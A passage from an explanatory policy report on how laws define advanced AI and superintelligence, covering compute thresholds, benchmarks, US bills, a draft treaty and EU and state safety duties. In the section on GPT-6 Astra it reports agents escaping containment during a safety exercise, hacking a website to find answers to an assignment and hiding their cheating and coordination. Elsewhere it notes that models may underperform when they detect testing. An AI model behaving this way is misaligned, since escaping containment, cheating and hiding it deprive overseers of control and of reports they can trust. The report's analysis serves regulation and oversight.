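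A fixed compute threshold also covers too many models as chips get cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, that tens of models were likely to pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the following months. Many of those would be ordinary models by then. The threshold can therefore cover last year's models from mid-sized companies but miss an efficient new one from a leading laboratory.

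Distillation is a more deliberate way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters is trained on those and four trillion other tokens. Training the student takes 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Generating the teacher's text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The Commission lets the developer leave out the 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used to train the teacher, so the total is 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

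The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. It probably would not cover this student model, which used about a twentieth of its teacher's compute.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training ends by using more compute when it answers. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, often solves problems that it fails when it answers immediately. Writing a million tokens of reasoning takes the 400-billion-parameter model roughly 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, about one part in 45 million of its training compute. A customer who paid for a thousand times as much reasoning might get a far more capable system, but its training compute would stay the same.

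A practical objection is that the developers of proprietary models haven't published exact totals, so outsiders have to estimate them, as Digital Magazin notes. This is less of a problem for the EU, where the Commission has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August 2026. A government without such powers would have to rely on the developer's word or on estimates by groups like Epoch AI.

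Some lawyers and economists object to compute thresholds altogether. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, considers a threshold based on compute alone a significant departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technique. The EU's drafters began with context-specific rules for AI systems and added the thresholds after large models such as ChatGPT appeared midway through the legislative process.

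### Why regulators still use it

A compute threshold can give regulators early warning, because developers can estimate how much compute a model will use before they train it. A large training run takes months of planning and requires reserving thousands of chips. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before the run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Capability tests cannot warn regulators this early because they require a model to test.

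A numerical threshold is also easy to apply. A company that forecasts bread sales for bakeries can do one multiplication and find that its software falls below the threshold by a factor of a million. Without a number, the company would need legal advice on whether its software was "advanced".

The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. That is a fair description, and it suggests using a compute threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The EU's threshold goes slightly further, since a developer above it takes on the full duties at once and keeps them unless the Commission accepts its arguments against them. A wrongly included company therefore bears a real burden, which is a reason to keep the threshold up to date.

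The EU had not changed the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in the official text as of late July 2026. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it adopts itself, and Article 51 requires one "when necessary" for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

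California's law takes longer to update. The state's Department of Technology is to advise legislators from 2027 on redefining the law's scope, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, and the legislature would then have to pass an amendment. South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree, without a vote in parliament. That may be the most practical arrangement for a threshold that will probably need changing every year or two, but it also lets a government raise the threshold more easily to benefit a favoured company.

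Raising the threshold would fix only half the problem. It would exempt ordinary models that have become cheap to train, but it would miss even more of the efficient and distilled models.

### Measuring what a model can do

Capability is formally the main test in the EU Act, and the compute threshold is a proxy for it. A model belongs in the strict class if it has capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the required level rises as the best models improve. The training method does not matter. A distilled or unusually efficient model would qualify if it performed as well as the most advanced ones.

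A regulator needs benchmarks to apply the test, but the Commission has not yet decided which ones count. LexisNexis reports that the February 2026 note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to postpone. In the meantime, the Commission has had to rely mainly on the 10<sup>25</sup> presumption.

Choosing a benchmark is difficult partly because good ones quickly become too easy. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected set of 43. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). The two scores come from different versions of the set, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

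If a legislature had written this benchmark into a statute in July 2025 with a pass mark of 50%, the law would at first have covered no model. Fourteen months later, the benchmark would still have worked as a fixed floor, but it could no longer have ranked the top models. If three models all score 98%, for example, it can't show which is ahead. That would be a problem for a definition like the EU's, which depends on comparing a model with the most advanced ones. Because a statute takes a year or more to amend, the legislature's updates would always come late.

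A mathematics score is also weak evidence about danger. A model might prove theorems but be very bad at breaking into a computer network, or the reverse. Regulators could instead test for specific dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can take over a small practice network without human help. Such a test would measure something closer to what the public fears, and its pass mark would remain meaningful after the best models had passed.

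Incentives are a harder problem. If a high score brings expensive duties, a developer has a reason not to try very hard to find its model's best performance. The model may also score below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. A regulator should probably treat a high score as good evidence that a model belongs in the strict class, and a low score as much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

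### The size of the company

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 also considers a developer's size. Most of the law's duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Legislators raised this figure during the bill's passage to address opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

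Revenue is easy to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. A revenue test also exempts university groups and young companies that couldn't afford a compliance department. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the rules by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

But a company's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its model is. A new laboratory might raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and have nothing to sell yet. In California it would have the lighter duties that apply to all frontier developers but not the heavier ones, however capable its model was. Because the law refers to the previous year's revenue, the laboratory could release a successful product in January and still avoid the heavier duties until the following January. Company size works best for deciding how much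 paperwork a company can bear, after another test has shown that its model counts as advanced.

### The number of users

The number of users shows how far a fault could spread. If a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in a million, ten users may never see one, but 100 million people each asking one question a day would receive about 100.

The EU uses this test as a supporting one that does not settle the matter alone. Under Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission also considers the number of registered end-users.

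A user count is least reliable for identifying advanced AI when developers consider a model too dangerous to release widely, because such a model has few users however capable it is. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

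The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before their developer places them on the market, so a company that kept its best system for internal work could argue that the rules don't apply to it. In California, training the model is enough for the rules to apply. This difference matters because an agent can cause damage from inside its developer's network before anyone has bought access to it.

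### Designation by an authority

An authority can also judge models individually. Under Article 51, the Commission can put a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP into the strict class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts.

The Commission has to weigh a list of criteria. The first few in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. If the compute figure is missing, the Commission can use the cost, duration or energy consumption of the training instead, which partly answers the objection about secrecy. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" that also covers users, autonomy and access to tools. In its answers to common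 questions about AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

Designation can therefore cover models that fall below a compute threshold. The student model with 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be a good candidate for designation if its developer gave it a browser and a command line and it proved nearly as skilled at hacking as its teacher.

Designation by the Commission is less predictable than a compute threshold, because a developer can calculate its compute a year ahead but not whether the Commission will designate its model. The rules reduce this uncertainty a little. Duties start only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, and after six months the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. But if a developer hid a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, its duties run from the moment the model met the condition, and it may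 face a fine.

The authority also has to know that the model exists and have people who can judge it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the members of the scientific panel took up their posts only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By that meeting, on 23 November, the panel had contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. Both developers are closely watched, and it would be harder to notice a distilled model from a company with 30 employees, which has no duty to announce that its model is unusually capable.

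A drafter could narrow that gap by adding a lower compute threshold, for example 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, above which a developer would only have to send the regulator a short notice and its test results. The regulator would then have a record of the student model and could decide whether the strict rules should apply to it. This would work only if the regulator had enough staff to read the notices.

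## Can a law define superintelligence?

Members of Congress have written definitions of superintelligence into at least two bills since 2025. Such definitions are harder to apply to a real model than to write, because most compare an AI system with people across nearly all mental work, and nobody has a test that broad. Some drafters have therefore proposed rules that don't require anyone to decide whether a system is superintelligent.

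### What a regulator would have to observe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". To apply this definition, a regulator would have to list the domains, choose a measure of performance in each, and decide how large a lead counts as "greatly". The regulator would also have to decide which humans to compare the system with, because software that drafts better contracts than the average adult may draft worse ones than the average lawyer.

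The details of a legal definition matter less if a superintelligence is far more capable than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. An inspector would have little need for a test to recognize such a system. Systems that are somewhat better than people at many things are harder to classify, and a law would have to deal with those first.

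Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment. The agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

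No regulator could calculate this score, because there are infinitely many environments and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for each. Researchers can estimate the score from a sample, but the formula gives far more weight to tiny puzzles than to complex tasks such as running a hospital. It also has no threshold for superintelligence, so a legislature would have to set one.

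*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers a more practical scheme. It rates a system's performance relative to that of people and classifies its breadth separately, so a system at any level can be "narrow" or "general".

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
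| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Superintelligence is general AI at level 5, the superhuman level. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only "emerging".

A regulator could apply this scheme to a single task fairly easily. It could ask 200 lawyers and a model to draft the same contract, and have other lawyers grade the results without knowing who wrote them. For a general rating, it would have to repeat the test on a wide range of tasks, and nobody has yet agreed which tasks to include. No sample of lawyers can show that a model beats every lawyer alive, as Level 5 requires. A legislature that used the scheme would do better to set its highest threshold at the 99th percentile, which a large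 enough sample can estimate.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025. Under the bill, AI is an "artificial superintelligence" if it exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these characteristics:

- It can work well on its own for "long stretches of time", pursuing broad objectives in settings that are open-ended.
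- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

Autonomy is the easiest of these to observe. An inspector can give a system a job, leave it alone and see how long it keeps making progress. But the bill doesn't specify whether a "long stretch" is a day or a year.

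The bill's breadth requirement is much weaker than Bostrom's. AI that merely matched people across most tasks would meet it, and most researchers would call that AGI. Whether a model meets the requirement also depends on how the regulator counts. Suppose the regulator lists 1,000 tasks in 20 domains, and eight of those domains, such as programming and mathematics, contain 600 of the tasks. A model that matches people on only those 600 has matched them on most tasks but in just eight of the 20 domains. The bill's wording is "most domains or tasks", so the developer and the regulator could each choose the count that suited them.

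The passage about self-modification is even looser. Because it includes the words "potentially" and "could plausibly", a lawyer might argue that it covers any model able to rewrite the software around it. The reference to unprecedented risks to humanity also requires a judgement about danger that no benchmark can provide.

The phrase "can easily be modified" prevents a developer from escaping the definition by removing a browser or a memory file that a customer could restore in an afternoon. But it also requires the inspector to assess versions of the model that nobody has built.

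The bill's sponsors avoided most of these difficulties by attaching no penalty to the definition. The duties fall on developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, who would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the model's learned numbers) on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence matters only for the department's research. Officials would assess whether the systems they tested might approach superintelligence and propose options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". A vague definition does less harm in research, because officials can report that a case is unclear.

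The bill has made little progress. Senator Marsha Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, lists no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Another tracker, The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee, which seems inconsistent with that referral. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

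### GPT-6 Astra under the Senate definition

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because of its near-perfect FrontierMath score.

The most striking evidence of autonomy comes from OpenAI's agents, though not necessarily from Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand of these agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination. The agents worked autonomously in an open-ended environment, but finishing an assignment is not obviously a "broad objective".

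| Requirement | Relevant evidence | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work on broad objectives | OpenAI's agents carried out an attack that nobody had ordered | Arguably met, but "long" and "broad" have no measure |
| Human level across most domains or tasks | A near-perfect score in research mathematics | Undecidable without a list of domains |
| Potential to modify itself and escape control | Agents that evaded containment, which is not the same as changing their own functions | Undecidable, because "potentially" has no threshold |

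Neither a regulator nor OpenAI could therefore prove whether Astra was a superintelligence under the bill. The answer is clearer under Bostrom's definition, because it requires a great lead in virtually all domains and one excellent mathematics score is far from enough to show that.

More high test scores would be only limited evidence that an AI system is superintelligent. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that computers have outperformed people at some specialised tasks for decades. Mathematics and programming are overrepresented in AI tests partly because a computer can check the answers. A claim of superiority in nearly all fields would also have to cover work that has no answer key, such as negotiating a divorce settlement or calming a frightened child.

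### A ban with prison sentences

Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose heavy penalties that depend on the definition of superintelligence. Their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined artificial superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A model that equalled people on 300 of 1,000 tasks might have met that definition. The legislation they introduced three weeks later narrowed it to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

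Under both versions, a system also counts as a superintelligence if it has sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. Hawley and Blumenthal require all of their characteristics, but here a system need only meet one of the two tests. The ban could therefore treat a system that was brilliant at designing viruses and poor at everything else as a superintelligence. That may be good safety policy, though it stretches the meaning of the word. The test is also hard to apply, because a regulator can't let a system try to overthrow a government to see whether it succeeds. The regulator could test component skills, such as hacking or persuasion, but would then have to guess whether together they were enough to disempower humanity.

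Individuals who recklessly breached certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning of what it forbids. An engineer training a model can't know in advance whether it will outperform people in 11 of 20 domains or only nine, so the sponsors would probably need much more precise wording for the ban to survive a challenge.

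The bill's temporary pause is more precise. It would stop the training, modification and fine-tuning of systems that use at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year. If the pause took effect, the bill would therefore work mainly through a compute threshold.

Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes.

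### A treaty that counts chips

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could test for that safely, so the treaty doesn't require a test. Its parties would presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits was aimed at superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to show that a project had broken a limit.

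| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between the monitoring line and those limits | Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Smaller training run | Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
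| Cluster of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

The chip limit makes the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak speed they perform about 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so they would need five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Someone with a secret cluster just under the limit could exceed the monitoring threshold in 18 days but couldn't realistically finish a prohibited run.

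This protection would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, the secret cluster could match the result of today's 10<sup>24</sup> run in about 68 days. They therefore also propose restricting research. Approved training could use only techniques on a published whitelist, and the parties would ban work that advanced general AI capabilities or undermined verification. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

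The treaty would greatly restrict AI development. The developer of DeepSeek-R1, a publicly available model that took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, could not train another like it. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would be 36 times over the limit. People could continue to use existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

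### Too late or too early

A rule that takes effect only once superintelligence exists is weak because the system may be able to resist enforcement. The Sanders–Casar bill would put the new department in charge of destroying any superintelligence, which by the bill's definition might be able to disempower humanity. The provision would work best against a system that technically met the definition without being that capable, or one that its developer still kept in a secure building.

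Stopping earlier is also simpler for inspectors. Before training, they only have to watch a few large clusters of chips. Afterwards, Scher and colleagues point out, they would also have to control how people run the finished model, which requires more intrusive supervision. If someone had copied the weights, inspectors would also have to find the copies.

A rule based on forecasts can ban models that would have been safe. Suppose forecasters correctly estimate a 10% chance that the next generation of models will be catastrophically dangerous. A ban on that generation would have a 90% chance of being unnecessary, in which case people would lose whatever medical research or cheaper software the models would have produced. The ban could still be worth it if the catastrophe were irreversible. Legislators would have to weigh these outcomes even if they had a more precise definition of superintelligence.

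### Earlier triggers

A law could reduce both problems by using a trigger that appears before superintelligence but is more specific than a forecast. The most discussed candidate is AI that carries out most AI research. Such recursive self-improvement might leave governments only months to respond. The Sanders–Casar press release lists the capacity to "develop new AI instead of humans" among the AI capabilities the bill would halt.

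The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is easy to count but misleading. AI could write 90% of the code while people chose every experiment and interpreted every result. A better test would be to give AI agents and human researchers the same unpublished problems and computing budget, then compare their results. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, did something similar in *RE-Bench* (2024). The best agents of the time scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. Those models are now old, but the reversal shows that a law would have to specify the time allowed for each task.

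Regulators could also look for the effects of automated research. If the computation needed for a given capability usually falls by a factor of three in a year, a laboratory that achieved the same reduction in four months would warrant an inspection. But a sudden jump wouldn't prove that AI was responsible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, a model design that human researchers invented, cut the required computation by a factor of about seven on its own.

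Signs of loss of control are another possible trigger. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that it includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that wrote 600 words when the user asked for 500 would meet this definition. A much better clause in the same definition covers AI that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". An inspector can test for this by sending shutdown commands at random moments during long tasks and checking from outside the system whether it stopped. Because a model might behave well when it detects a test, the inspector would also need records of incidents in ordinary use. One failed shutdown could be a software bug, so it should lead to an investigation before any ban.

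Other bills from 2026 don't depend on superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This could cover a danger the drafters hadn't foreseen, but the secretary would have to recognise it in time and be willing to act. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to shut their systems down. This largely avoids the timing problem because the duty applies before anything goes wrong, but it would still fail against a system that could disable the switch.

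### What a rival government would need to detect

Governments might also want to detect these signs in each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The threat works only if a state can tell that a rival is close early enough to sabotage its project.

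Satellites and power consumption can reveal a large data centre, and records of chip sales can suggest how much computing is inside. But a state would need spies, inspectors or access to the laboratory's computers to learn whether the chips are answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated researchers. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same data centre and disagree about whether its owner had crossed the threshold, and one might attack a harmless project. Deterrence therefore needs an observable trigger even more than a domestic law does, because no court would hear the evidence before an attack.

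### Does the word belong in policy at all?

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that predictions of imminent superintelligence rest on three uncertain assumptions: that more data and computing will keep producing better models, that companies can keep paying for them, and that statistical methods can eventually reproduce the full breadth of human intelligence. He considered it more useful to see AI as part of a decades-long growth in the use of data and mathematics, with familiar problems such as privacy and discrimination.

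His main concern was how the word might affect policy. Officials have limited time, and working on superintelligence would leave them less of it for existing products. He cited commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available. He also warned that fear of superintelligence could justify expensive measures, such as licences for training, that only large companies could afford. And if governments treated AI as a matter of national security, they would discuss it in forums that exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries.

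Scher and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason to act early. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. They add that a halt would reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so people who doubt the extinction argument might still support it. Rendall and colleagues accept that future capabilities are highly uncertain but argue that any analysis of an AI race is incomplete if it ignores the loss of human control. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

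O'Shaughnessy wrote that people usually turned out to have a central role in the most impressive examples of AI autonomy. That part of his case is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. But the attack also supports his view that AI needn't be superintelligent to cause serious policy problems. His warning about costs applies to the draft treaty, which would forbid training models much like those people already use every day.

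Hawley has since proposed a rule that doesn't require defining superintelligence. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his plan to hold companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. If an agent crashed a hospital's system, a court could apply that rule without deciding how intelligent the agent was. Liability might also make developers more careful, as Hawley predicts, but a court can award damages only after harm has occurred.

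## How does "safe and reliable" become a duty that can be enforced?

A court can make a developer pay after an accident, but most AI safety laws also require companies to act beforehand. To make "safe and reliable" an enforceable duty, a legislature has to name who must act, require something an inspector can check, and set a penalty. The European Union has done this for high-risk systems and for the most capable models. South Korea also has separate duties for each group, while California, New York and Illinois have concentrated on the most capable models.

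### An emergency-call system under EU law

Suppose a company sells software that sorts emergency calls by urgency, so that dispatchers deal with probable heart attacks first. The EU AI Act classifies this use as high-risk. The company must therefore comply with Article 9, on risk management, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 9 requires a documented process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The company has to:

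1. identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. estimate how serious they are, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse;
3. add any risks that appear in data from real use;
4. take measures against them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

For the call software, the list of risks might include callers with strong accents, children who can't describe symptoms, and silent calls. The company must also test the software against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. If it had decided that the software may rank no more than one cardiac arrest in 500 as non-urgent, and the tests found one in 200, it couldn't then declare that one in 200 was good enough.

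Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The company must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. The choice of metric matters because an overall figure can hide poor results for some callers. If one caller in ten has a strong accent, the software can be right for only 80% of those callers and still be right for 96% of callers overall. The software must also cope with faults, for example by passing calls to a dispatcher when it fails, and withstand attacks such as tampering with its training data.

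To show that it has met these requirements, the company compiles a technical file with signed and dated test reports, has the system keep logs, signs a declaration of conformity, and keeps the file for ten years. The company assesses its own conformity for this kind of software, so no outsider has to check it before the first sale. A national authority can demand the file later and order the company to fix or withdraw the product. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of up to €60,000.

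The authority can therefore prove a breach before anyone is hurt. If the file contains no threshold set before testing, the company has breached Article 9 even if the software works perfectly. A company could also follow every step and still sell software that misses a heart attack.

The weak point is the word "appropriate", which European technical standards are supposed to make specific. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as the call software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

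### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

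The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show compliance with Article 55. Developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did that month, must show compliance another way.

A signatory writes a safety framework and applies it to each new model. The signatory must examine at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and promises not to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find qualified evaluators.

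The developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But a signatory has to publish summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A developer that set its acceptable risk very high could still be breaking the law, because Article 55 requires it to reduce the risk whatever its framework permits. The Commission can evaluate the model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. As with high-risk systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

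### Three American states with nearly the same law

New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's SB 53. New York's governor signed a replacement text for the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws reach "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world", because they apply to any such developer whose models users in one of the three states can access.

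All three laws deal only with "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. These laws therefore do not cover most of the harms that national policies address. For example, if a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would not meet the definition.

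Large frontier developers have most of the duties. Each must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it measures dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, and manages risk from models it uses internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use.

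None of the laws sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed. So a developer could lawfully report that its new model posed a substantial risk of helping terrorists and release it the same day, if its framework allowed the release.

The wording differs in places that might matter in court. In California and Illinois, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A developer that never hired outside testers might satisfy California's requirement by saying so in a sentence, but would have a harder time in New York. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures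 Act* sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file one.

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but its framework and audit duties begin in 2028. That may be why Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for the whole act.

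### How fast a developer must report

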